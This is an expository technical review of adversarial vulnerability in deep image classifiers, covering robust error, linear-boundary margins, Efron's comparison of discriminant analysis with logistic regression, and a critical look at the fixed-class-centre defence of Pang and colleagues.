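# Adversarial Vulnerability, Statistical Efficiency and Sample Size in Deep Classifiers

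## Robust error, linear heads and statistical efficiency

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained classifier to give wrong answers on inputs that differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. The best-known cases are in image recognition, where a network that labels nearly every test photograph correctly will mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) traces the first work on the problem to spam filters and malware detectors, and lists later cases in speech recognition and question answering.

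Some explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability to the network having too few training examples, or to its last layer making poor use of the examples it had. Evaluating these statistical explanations requires some geometry of linear classifiers and some classical statistics.

### Measuring vulnerability

A classifier f takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities, and returns a label. An adversarial example for x, whose true label is y, is a changed input x + δ with

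f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed value of ‖δ‖, the size of the change in some norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes both the budget and the norm in the definition, because a claim of robustness has no definite meaning without them. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets an attacker alter every pixel by up to 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change across all coordinates. Neither norm matches human perception very well.

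The standard error of a classifier is the share of unperturbed inputs it misclassifies. (In statistics, the same term usually refers to the spread of an estimate.) The classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Since δ = 0 is always within the budget, robust error is never below standard error.

Standard error and robust error can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network with a standard error of 5.22% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's robust error is 100% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The leaderboard's top entry in April 2026 had a standard error of 6.32% and a robust error of 26.29%.

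Nobody can try every perturbation, so a measured robust error usually depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack can raise it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined a defence that picks at random between two networks for each input. On CIFAR-10, the defence had a robust error of 38.9% under the usual attack and 59.3% under an attack built for such ensembles, which is worse than one of the two networks on its own. A certificate does not depend on the attack, because it is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer at a given point, but certificates tend to be conservative.

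The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the training data; adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In practice the inner maximum is only approximate. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps that increase the loss and moves the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

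### The feature map and the head

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, describe the two parts of a deep classifier as a nonlinear transformation (the feature map), which turns the input x into a feature vector z, and a linear classifier (the linear head), which acts on z. For each class k, the head computes a score ⟨w_k, z⟩ + b_k, a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, and predicts the class with the largest score. The head is usually softmax regression, which also converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. With two classes, softmax regression reduces to logistic regression.

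The boundary between two classes is the set of feature vectors on which their scores tie. Because the head is linear, this set is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, so its geometry is exact and easy to work with. Most of the mathematics of adversarial examples starts there. But the attacker's budget applies to the input x, while the head acts on the feature vector z, and how far z moves when x moves by ε depends on the feature map.

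### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear rule assigns an input x to class +1 or −1 by the sign of s = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. How large must a perturbation of x be to reach the decision boundary, s = 0?

The perturbation has to cancel the score, so ⟨w, δ⟩ = −s. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do:

|⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |s| / ‖w‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this bound; for finite q, it changes coordinate i in proportion to |w_i| raised to the power q − 1, with the sign that shrinks the score. The distance from x to the boundary, its margin, is therefore

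|⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖_q,

or |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖_q when there is no offset.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), with true label +1. The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. In the ℓ2 norm, the margin is the score divided by ‖w‖₂ = 5, which gives 2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). In the ℓ∞ norm, the margin is the score divided by ‖w‖₁ = 7, which gives about 1.43. The attacker reaches the boundary at roughly (0.57, −0.43) by lowering both coordinates by that amount. With a budget of 1.5, an ℓ∞ attacker can therefore change the predicted label, but an ℓ2 attacker cannot. Multiplying w by ten leaves both margins the same, because the score and the norms also grow by a factor of ten.

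The formula also gives the robust error of any linear rule. If a point on the boundary counts as a mistake, an attacker can force an error on (x, y) exactly when

y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_q.

When ε = 0, only misclassified points meet the condition. As ε grows, the condition also covers correctly classified points in a widening band on either side of the boundary.

### Many small changes in high dimension

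*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Early explanations, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples in 2013, had attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity and to overfitting. The 2014 calculation uses the dual norm again. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε‖w‖₁. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn, so doubling the number of coordinates doubles the shift, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε.

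A large shift does harm only if the score itself does not grow just as fast. In an example from Zhao, the label Y is +1 or −1, and each of d coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean ηY and variance 1. Suppose η = 0.03 and d = 10,000. Guessing Y from the sign of one coordinate fails 48.8% of the time. The sum of all the coordinates has mean 300Y and standard deviation 100, so guessing from its sign fails only 0.13% of the time. If an attacker moves each coordinate by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of its standard deviation, the mean of the sum becomes −300Y and the same rule fails 99.87% of the time.

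Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each coordinate moves by 0.06 with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum shifts by about 6, compared with 600 under the attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, the ℓ2 length of the random noise a classifier tolerates exceeds that of the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. They also tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 5s, with images scaled to length 1. It tolerated random noise of length 0.97 on average, but an adversarial change of length 0.08 was enough to flip its answer.

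Goodfellow and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For logistic regression on 3s and 7s, where the calculation is exact, changing each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. For nonlinear networks, they replaced the loss with its linear approximation at x and moved each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which they named the fast gradient sign method. A deep network had an error of 89.4% under this method. Adversarial training with the same method reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

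These results show that a single linear step is enough to fool such networks. They are weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, since a strongly curved function can also fail after one step in its steepest direction. Fawzi and colleagues instead blamed classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. They showed that for two equally common classes, a linear rule with zero standard error has an average ℓ2 margin of at most half the distance between the class means. Every accurate linear rule is therefore fragile if the means nearly coincide.

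Their illustration uses four-pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with all pixels slightly brightened for one class and darkened for the other. A linear rule can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, with a margin of 0.1 when the brightness shift is 0.05 per pixel. A quadratic rule based on the line's orientation also separates them perfectly, with a margin of about 0.71 regardless of the shift. Both rules have zero standard error, but the quadratic rule is about seven times as robust when the shift is 0.05.

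All these arguments take the weights as given. In a real network they come from fitting a finite sample.

### Learning the rule from data

Suppose a farm shop sorts hen eggs from duck eggs by weight alone. It receives equal numbers of each. Hen eggs average 60 g and duck eggs 75 g, and both weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 g. The best possible rule puts the cutoff at 67.5 g and misclassifies 6.7% of eggs, because the two weight ranges overlap. This rule is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest standard classification error for a known data distribution. More data cannot lower that error, but more information about each egg can. The averages are three standard deviations apart, so the Mahalanobis distance Δ between the classes is 3. With more than one feature, the within-class covariance matrix replaces the standard deviation.

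The shop does not know the true averages, so it weighs some eggs whose kind it knows and computes a cut from them. Its rule for computing a cut from a sample is an estimator. If it weighs five eggs of each kind and cuts halfway between the two sample averages, it will misclassify 7.6% of future eggs on average. The excess over 6.7% is estimation error. To bring the expected error below 7%, the shop needs 16 eggs of each kind, which is the rule's sample complexity for that target.

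A recipe that uses medians instead of averages approaches the same cut, but in large samples it needs about 57% more eggs to be equally precise, so it is less statistically efficient. Pang and colleagues similarly define the relative efficiency of two estimators for classifiers as the ratio of their expected errors in excess of the Bayes error, in the limit of many samples.

The shop's first recipe is a one-feature version of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, estimates that covariance and the class means, and derives the boundary from them. Logistic regression, the usual head of a deep network, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and fits the label probabilities directly. Bradley Efron proved in 1975 that it is less efficient than LDA when the Gaussian assumption holds.

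Efficiency and sample complexity describe how quickly a rule approaches the best one, but the best rule may not be robust. If a dishonest supplier can alter each egg's weight by up to 5 g, the Bayes cut at 67.5 g has a robust error of 30.9%, and no other cut does better, however many eggs the shop has weighed.

### Four sources of robust error

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, ask what separates an adversarial attack from a mistake due to finite data or a limited model. As part of their answer, they single out consistent attacks, which are perturbations that change the classifier's answer but not the input's true score. In their linear setting, they also distinguish a particular estimator's shortfall from the shortfall that remains for the best possible estimator at the same sample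 size. A deep network adds a learned feature map, which raises the question of how much of a measured robust error comes from each of these sources.

- Too few samples: even the best estimator would still be far from the rule it is trying to learn.
- An inefficient head: another way of fitting the last layer would get closer with the same samples and the same features.
- Fragile features: the feature map relies on patterns that predict the label in ordinary data and that a small perturbation can reverse.
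- A fragile distribution: the classes lie so close together, relative to the budget, that the Bayes classifier itself has a high robust error.

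## How much more data logistic regression needs than discriminant analysis

The suspicion that a network's head wastes data rests on a result from before deep learning. Efron (1975) took data that fit LDA's assumptions exactly and calculated how much faster LDA approaches the Bayes error than logistic regression does. In typical cases, he found logistic regression to be "between one half and two thirds as effective" as LDA. Deep networks usually have logistic regression heads, so they could be fragile because their heads learn slowly.

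### Two ways to estimate one boundary

Efron's setting has two classes. Within each class, the p features follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and a shared covariance Σ. The classes make up shares π₊ and π₋ of the data. The log-odds of the positive class are then exactly linear in the features:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = β₀ + ⟨β, x⟩,

with β = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and β₀ = log(π₊/π₋) − ½⟨β, μ₊ + μ₋⟩.

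The Bayes classifier predicts the positive class whenever this expression is above zero. LDA puts its estimates of the shares, the means and the covariance into the formulas for β and β₀, while logistic regression chooses the β and β₀ that make the observed labels most probable, given the observed inputs. With unlimited data, both methods arrive at the same weights, so they differ only in how quickly their estimates approach those weights as the sample grows.

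LDA needs less data than logistic regression because it also uses the distribution of the inputs. The probability of an example is P(y|x)·P(x), and logistic regression fits only P(y|x). In the Gaussian model, the inputs form two clusters even without labels, and the positions of those clusters help locate the boundary.

### From noisy weights to extra mistakes

Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, extended Efron's analysis to other classifiers. Like him, they first transform the features so that the covariance is the identity matrix and the class means lie at Δ/2 and −Δ/2 on the first axis. The transformation changes neither method's predictions. For equal class sizes and a large sample of n examples, the expected excess over the Bayes error is

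φ(Δ/2) / (4Δn) · (σ₀₀ + σ₂₂ + … + σ_pp),

where φ is the standard normal density and σ_jj/n is the variance of the j-th estimated weight. The term σ₀₀ comes from errors in the offset, which shift the boundary, and the others come from errors that tilt it. The weight on the first feature is missing because an error there only rescales the score.

For LDA, each variance in the sum is 4 + Δ². For logistic regression, each is 1 divided by the average of P(1 − P), where P is the true probability that an input belongs to the positive class. An input with P = 0.5 adds 0.25 to that average, while one with P = 0.99 adds only 0.0099. Logistic regression therefore learns mostly from inputs whose label is uncertain, which are rare when the classes are well separated.

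The relative efficiency is LDA's excess error divided by that of logistic regression. With equal class sizes, n and p cancel:

efficiency = (4 + Δ²) · average of P(1 − P)
= (1 + Δ²/4) · exp(−Δ²/8) · ∫ φ(x) / cosh(Δx/2) dx.

At Δ = 1, the average is 0.199 and the efficiency is 5 × 0.199 = 0.995. At Δ = 4, the average is about 0.017 and the efficiency is 0.343. Numerical integration reproduces Efron's figures, as Lee and Wang reprint them, to three decimals. The next table also shows what the efficiency means in training examples needed and in extra mistakes, with the mistakes calculated for ten features and 10,000 training examples.

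| Δ | Bayes error | Efficiency | Examples needed to match LDA with 1,000 | Extra mistakes per 100,000 inputs, LDA | Extra mistakes per 100,000 inputs, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1,005 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1,112 | 24 | 27 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1,560 | 14 | 22 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2,915 | 7 | 20 |

Efron's "one half to two thirds" corresponds to a Δ of roughly 3 to 3.5. At Δ = 3, the separation of the hen and duck eggs, logistic regression needs 56% more examples than LDA. At Δ = 6, it needs about 24 times as many, but the extra examples would prevent few mistakes. The Bayes classifier makes 1,350 mistakes per million inputs at this separation, and with ten features and 100,000 examples, the formula gives about one more for LDA and 18 more for logistic regression.

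Unequal class sizes usually make logistic regression less efficient relative to LDA. If one class has 90% of the data and Δ = 3, the relative efficiency falls from 0.641 to 0.511 when there are very many features, so logistic regression needs almost twice as many examples as LDA. With a single feature, the efficiency instead rises slightly, to 0.667.

The ratio for error rates also applies to hypothesis tests about the weights, whatever the number of variables, as Ruiz-Velasco (1991) found in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant Analysis*.

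Some heads that don't model the inputs lose less efficiency than logistic regression does. At Δ = 3, Lee and Wang calculate an efficiency of 0.541 for the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin, and 0.678 for a variant that squares its loss. That variant is more efficient than logistic regression at every separation they tried. Least-squares regression on labels of +1 and −1 gives the same weights as LDA, up to a constant factor.

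All of these figures are limits as the sample grows with the number of features fixed. Lee and Wang simulated five features with 50 to 1,000 examples, and the methods ranked as the theory predicts. They also simulated 100 features with 100 examples at Δ = 2, where the theory no longer applies and every method needs some regularisation. When all the features carried a little information about the class, regularised LDA had an excess error of 8.6 percentage points, against 9.5 for penalised logistic regression. When only one feature was informative, the excess errors were 8.5 and 15.7 points. Lee and Wang caution that LDA's lead here may come from differences in regularisation rather than from its model of the inputs.

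### When the model of the inputs is wrong

Generative classifiers, such as LDA, model the inputs of each class, while discriminative classifiers, such as logistic regression, model only the labels. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simpler generative method that treats the features as independent within each class. For Gaussian features with a shared variance, naive Bayes is LDA with the correlations set to zero.

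Ng and Jordan concluded that naive Bayes can approach its own best error with a number of examples proportional to log p, where p is the number of features, whereas the standard bound for logistic regression is proportional to p. Naive Bayes estimates a few quantities for each feature separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a sample of order log p is enough to get all of them roughly right. The classifier's score is a sum of p terms, so the errors in those terms can accumulate. But if a fixed share of the features is informative, the score also grows in proportion to p, and the errors rarely change its sign.

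Naive Bayes has a higher final error than logistic regression when the features are not independent. Ng and Jordan's proofs treat logistic regression as if it minimised classification error directly, in which case it converges to the best linear rule. They therefore predicted that naive Bayes would do better on small samples and logistic regression on large ones. Experiments on 15 standard datasets mostly showed that pattern, though on a few small datasets logistic regression never caught up.

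This gap looks much larger than Efron's, but it depends on a stronger assumption, that the features are independent. Ordinary LDA has to estimate every correlation, and its covariance estimate is singular until the number of examples exceeds the number of features, so log p examples are not enough. Assuming independence avoids this problem but can increase error when features are correlated. In Lee and Wang's simulation with 100 features and 100 examples, the version of LDA that ignores correlations had an excess error of 8.5 points on independent features and 24.5 points when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. Penalised logistic regression had an excess error of 13.4 points in the correlated case.

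Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and added LDA with a full covariance matrix. On the eight datasets with continuous features, full LDA did better than logistic regression on small training sets and about equally well on large ones, even though a standard test rejected normality for 234 of the 235 features. Xue and Titterington doubt that the two regimes are reliable in general and argue that the choice of method depends on how much one trusts the model of the inputs.

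Logistic regression does not automatically do better when LDA's assumptions are wrong, either. Lee and Wang calculated the large-sample errors for a case where one class is more spread out than the other, so no linear rule is optimal. The support vector machine had the lowest error, followed by LDA and the squared-loss variant.

### Heads on deep features

Researchers can compare classifier heads on a deep network's features by freezing the trained network and refitting only its last layer. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several pretrained vision models. Naive Bayes always converged much faster than logistic regression. The two regimes "almost" appeared, but only for models pretrained on labelled images.

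More recent results are mixed. Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, used LDA to compress frozen features and then fitted logistic regression to the compressed features. On two datasets with broad categories, the compression improved accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 4.5 percentage points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it reduced accuracy with all six networks. The bird dataset has only about 30 training images per class, compared with 500 in the other two, so the results do not fit a simple rule that LDA helps most when data are scarce. Kumar and colleagues think the compression discards subtle cues that distinguish similar species. A noisy covariance estimate could have the same effect.

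When the feature map is trained together with the head, even the gain in accuracy may disappear. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) compared an LDA head with a softmax head on identical networks and found essentially the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. Efron's analysis doesn't cover this case because it holds the features fixed, while here they can adapt to either head.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) fitted logistic regression to the internal activations of three language models, on tasks such as telling true statements from false ones. Along the fitted directions the classes looked largely Gaussian, as Efron assumed, and the estimated Δ was above 20 on every task, although estimates of Δ tend to run high when there are many features and few examples. At Δ = 20, Efron's formula gives an efficiency of about 2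 × 10⁻²¹. Taken literally, this means logistic regression would need about 5 × 10²⁰ times as much data as LDA. Yet Ying and colleagues could replace the logistic direction with the LDA direction with almost no effect on their results.

The formula fails here because classes this far apart are linearly separable in any realistic sample. On separable data, the unregularised logistic estimate does not exist, because scaling up a weight vector that classifies every training example correctly always makes the labels more probable. Efron's limit starts to apply only when the sample is large enough to contain many inputs near the boundary.

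The boundary a network's head learns on separable features depends on the training procedure. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that gradient descent on the logistic loss leads to the max-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This seems at odds with the claim that the head causes fragility, although the margin is measured at training points in feature space, not at new inputs in pixel space.

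### What a slow head does to robust error

Efron's ratio measures excess error on unperturbed inputs, whereas robust error depends on the distance to the boundary. Pang and colleagues, whose network with fixed class centres was inspired by Efron, proved that for equal class sizes the expected distance from an input to the ideal LDA boundary depends on Δ alone. By their formula, it rises from 0.90 at Δ = 1 to 2.02 at Δ = 4, in units of the within-class standard deviation. Logistic regression converges to the same boundary, so in the limit it has the same margins. In Efron's setting its efficiency falls as Δ grows, so it is least efficient for the classes that are hardest to attack.

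With finite data, the two heads differ slightly in robust error. Suppose Δ = 4, there are ten features with a within-class standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 training examples, and an attacker can move the feature vector by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. The Bayes classifier then has a standard error of 2.28% and a robust error of 15.87%. The expected robust error is about 15.89% for LDA and 15.95% for logistic regression. Logistic regression's excess over the Bayes classifier is still about three times LDA's, as Efron's ratio would suggest. But even the Bayes classifier has nearly all of this error, so a better head could remove less than a tenth of a percentage point.

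The choice of head can matter a great deal in a constructed case. Suppose one of the nine uninformative features has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1. Neither method's standard test error changes, because both adjust to the units of a feature, but the noise in that feature's weight is 100 times larger. The ideal weight vector has length 4, all of it on the informative feature. A typical error in the rescaled feature's weight is about 4.5 for LDA and 7.6 for logistic regression, which lengthens the weight vector to about 6.0 and 8.6.

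An error of that size lengthens the weight vector, and since the margin is the score divided by that length, a much smaller perturbation can now change the classification. Robust error rises to about 31% for LDA and 56% for logistic regression, while standard error stays at about 2.3% for both. Ordinary inputs hardly vary along the small feature, so test data do not reveal the bad weight, but an attacker can move inputs along that feature as far as the budget allows. A million training examples would bring the robust error of logistic regression back down to about 16%, and a penalty on large weights would also help.

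Efron's ratio is 0.343 in both examples. The robustness lost to an inefficient head can still range from a negligible amount to most of the total, depending on how large the feature map makes the features relative to the attacker's budget.

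## Fixed class centres as a defence

If a softmax head is slow to learn good weights, one remedy is to fix them in advance. Pang and colleagues tried this in 2018, starting from Efron's finding that logistic regression falls furthest behind LDA when the classes are far apart or unequal in size. Their Max-Mahalanobis LDA network has an LDA head with one centre per class. They place the centres as far apart as possible before training, then train only the feature map. In their abstract, they describe these networks as "significantly more robust to adversarial attacks".

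### How far apart the centres can be

Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around that class's centre, with the identity matrix as covariance, and all classes are equally common. For two classes with centres μ_i and μ_j, LDA's weight vector is μ_i − μ_j, and its length is the distance Δ between the centres. For a feature vector from class i, the score has mean Δ²/2 and standard deviation Δ. Dividing by the length of the weight vector gives the signed distance to the boundary, which is normal with mean Δ/2 and standard deviation 1. Pang and colleagues take the average of its absolute value:

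E[d] = √(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average distance grows with Δ, and above Δ = 10 it is practically equal to Δ/2. For small Δ the formula is too generous, because the absolute value counts a misclassified input as if it were safely on the right side. As Δ shrinks towards zero, the average distance approaches 0.80, although LDA is then close to guessing.

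Pang and colleagues define the robustness of the whole classifier as the smallest average distance over all pairs of classes, and they approximate it by half the smallest distance between two centres. Moving every centre outwards would increase this number without limit, so they cap the squared length of each centre at C. They also require the centres to sum to zero. For L classes, they prove that

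smallest Δ/2 ≤ √(LC / (2(L − 1))).

The smallest squared distance between two centres cannot exceed the average. Because the centres sum to zero, the squared distances over all ordered pairs add up to 2L times the sum of the squared lengths, which is at most 2L²C. There are L(L − 1) ordered pairs, so the average is at most 2LC/(L − 1). The bound is half the square root of this upper limit.

The centres reach the bound only if they all have squared length C and every pair is equally far apart. Two centres then lie at opposite ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is a simplex, and L centres fit into any feature space with at least L − 1 dimensions. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) uses the present name for this arrangement, a simplex equiangular tight frame, and gives an explicit formula. In the notation used here,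 it is

μ_i = √(CL / (L − 1)) · U(e_i − ē),

where e_1 to e_L are perpendicular unit vectors, ē is their average, and U places the result in the feature space without changing lengths or angles.

With ten classes and C = 100, the bound is √(1000/18), or about 7.45. The centres are then 14.9 apart, and the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Ten perpendicular centres of the same length would have a half-distance of 7.07, so the optimal arrangement is only about 5% better. With 100 classes, the advantage falls to about half a percent.

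### Training the feature map

The head applies Bayes' rule to the assumed Gaussians. If class k has share π_k of the data, its probability given the feature vector z is proportional to π_k · exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²). All the centres have the same length, so the squared terms cancel between classes and leave the score

⟨μ_k, z⟩ + log π_k.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) later showed, in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, that this is the score of an ordinary softmax head with frozen weights. Training adjusts the feature map to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss, −log P(y|z). The only new hyperparameter is C, which Pang and colleagues set to 100 by cross-validation on CIFAR-10, because the classes overlap when C is too small and the network tends to overfit when it is too large.

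A full fit of the Gaussian model would also include a term −log P(z), which trains the network to produce features with the assumed distribution. Pang and colleagues left it out because they assumed the features already had that distribution. The network's test error is too high for this to be true. If the features of the ten classes followed unit Gaussians around these centres, the classifier would make fewer than one mistake per trillion inputs, but it misclassified 8.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

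### Where Efron's saving goes

The saving in samples that Efron found for LDA comes from estimating the head's weights more precisely. A head with fixed centres has no weights to estimate, so it can't gain from this. The training loss also fits only P(y|z), as logistic regression does. The network shares the form of LDA's decision rule but not its estimation method, so any robustness it has must come from something other than this saving.

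Fixing the centres doesn't rule out any decision boundaries, either. Take any softmax network with scores h_1 to h_L, and add a linear layer that turns those scores into the feature vector

z = (L − 1)/(LC) · (h_1μ_1 + … + h_Lμ_L).

With equal class shares, the fixed head then gives class j the score h_j minus the average of h over all classes. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change any prediction, so the new network has the same adversarial examples as the old one. Fixed centres can therefore help only if they lead training to a different feature map, and the theorem about distances between centres cannot show whether they do.

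### The 2018 tests

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a standard image network, with each type of head. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the standard error was 0.35% with fixed centres and 0.38% with a softmax head. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.04% with fixed centres and 7.13% with softmax. The two networks used different optimisers, so the head may not be the only reason for the differences.

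The attacks on CIFAR-10 seemed to show a much larger difference in the other direction. Pixel values covered a range of 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 is about ten of the 255 brightness steps. The table gives the accuracy under three of the attacks.

| Attack | Head | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, any wrong class | Softmax | 20.0% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| One step, any wrong class | Fixed centres | 91.3% | 90.7% | 89.5% |
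| Iterative, any wrong class | Softmax | 5.5% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Iterative, any wrong class | Fixed centres | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Softmax | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Fixed centres | 70.0% | 42.5% | 31.2% |

The network with fixed centres kept 91.2% accuracy under the iterative attack at the smallest budget, while the softmax network kept 5.5%. Adversarial training raised the softmax figure to 7.0% at best. But Pang and colleagues used a weak form of adversarial training, in which they generated adversarial examples from a finished network and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of those and ordinary images. In the 2019 paper, softmax networks trained against an iterative attack kept about 48% to 54% accuracy at a slightly smaller budget.

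One warning sign in the results for fixed centres is that accuracy under the untargeted iterative attack fell by only 1.5 points when the attack budget increased fivefold to ε = 0.20. At that budget, the attacker can change each pixel by a fifth of its range, and Pang and colleagues note that people can usually see changes above 0.05.

The other is that the targeted attack did more damage than the untargeted ones. The targeted attack alters each image so that the network will assign it to the class it initially gave the lowest probability. Each success is also a misclassification, so a working untargeted attack should do at least as well. Yet at ε = 0.20, accuracy was 31.2% under the targeted attack and 89.7% under the untargeted one. The true robust error was therefore at least 68.8%, and the untargeted attack missed most of those errors. The softmax network shows the same reversal, but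 the difference is only a few percentage points.

Pang and colleagues also used an optimisation-based attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network instead of staying within a fixed limit. It succeeded on nearly every image for both networks. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, in brightness steps. Mean distortion on CIFAR-10 was 2.80 with fixed centres and 0.67 with softmax, and on MNIST it was 16.32 with fixed centres and 8.56 with softmax. Pang and colleagues concluded that fixed centres force an attacker to make much larger changes.

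These distortions are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 91.2% under the iterative attack. That attack could change every pixel by about ten steps, while the optimisation-based attack fooled the network almost every time with a root-mean-square change of 2.80. The comparison isn't exact, because an optimised change can exceed ten steps on a few pixels. Still, it suggests that the iterative attack missed adversarial examples within its limit.

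For 1% to 5% of the images, the optimised change used to attack the network with fixed centres visibly resembled the object in the picture, compared with less than 0.1% for the softmax network. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign of more robust features, although most of the changes still looked like random noise.

### Unequal classes

Pang and colleagues also tested their network on unbalanced data, where LDA usually has a larger advantage according to Efron's result. They made 20 reduced versions of CIFAR-10 by keeping each image in the training and test sets with a probability that depended on its class. In ten versions, the probabilities ran from 0.1 to 1.0 and were assigned to the classes in random order. In the other ten, one class kept all its images and the rest kept about a fifth. The network with fixed centres had the higher accuracy on almost all 20 datasets.

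It did not do this by using extra information about class sizes, since Pang and colleagues set all the shares π_k in the head equal. Using the true shares made little difference. If one class is ten times as common as another, its score rises by log 10, or 2.3, while the scores of a feature vector at one of the centres differ by 111.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The first ten datasets contain about 55% of the original images and the other ten about 28%, so all twenty are smaller as well as unbalanced. A balanced dataset of the same size would have shown which mattered, but Pang and colleagues didn't report one. Efron's theorem is again a poor explanation, because the head estimates no weights. A simpler possibility is that fixed, equally long centres prevent the head from favouring common classes. These tests measured accuracy on unperturbed images, so they provide no evidence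 about robust error.

### Pulling the features towards the centres

The 2019 paper identified a weakness in the earlier method. A softmax loss depends only on the differences between scores, so moving a feature vector further from the boundary can keep lowering its loss, whether or not the vector gets closer to its class centre. The features of a class can therefore end up thinly spread over a large region. Freezing the head's weights does not prevent this.

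Pang and colleagues therefore replaced the softmax loss with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss,

½‖z − μ_y‖²,

which is smallest when the feature vector lies exactly on the centre of its true class. The centres are the same simplex as before, and the network still predicts the class with the nearest centre.

The 2019 paper also changed the justification. It cites the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification can require many more samples than ordinary classification, and argues that if the features of each class are packed tightly together, each one will have "locally sufficient samples" around it for robust learning. It defines sample density as the number of training points per unit of volume in feature space, and shows that this density rises steeply as the centre loss approaches zero.

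This is an intuition about sample complexity, not a theorem. A network can make the density arbitrarily high by mapping all the training images of a class to nearly the same point. The number of images stays the same, and a small perturbation to one of them may still move its features far from the centre. The result by Schmidt and colleagues concerns independent samples from the input distribution, and changing the loss cannot supply these.

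Pang and colleagues retested the 2018 method alongside the new one, at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. With 50 attack steps, the older network kept at most 1% accuracy under a targeted attack and 9.7% under an untargeted one, compared with 91.2% a year earlier under an untargeted attack with a larger budget. In the earlier test, the optimisation-based attack needed about four times as much distortion to fool this network as to fool the softmax network. In the retest, it needed only about 1.4 times as much.

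Under the 50-step untargeted attack, the network trained with the centre loss kept an accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for softmax. On unperturbed images, the two were almost equal, at 92.7% and 92.9%. With randomly chosen centres instead of the simplex, the network still kept 18.4% under attack. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from pulling features together, and less from the optimal arrangement in the 2018 theorem.

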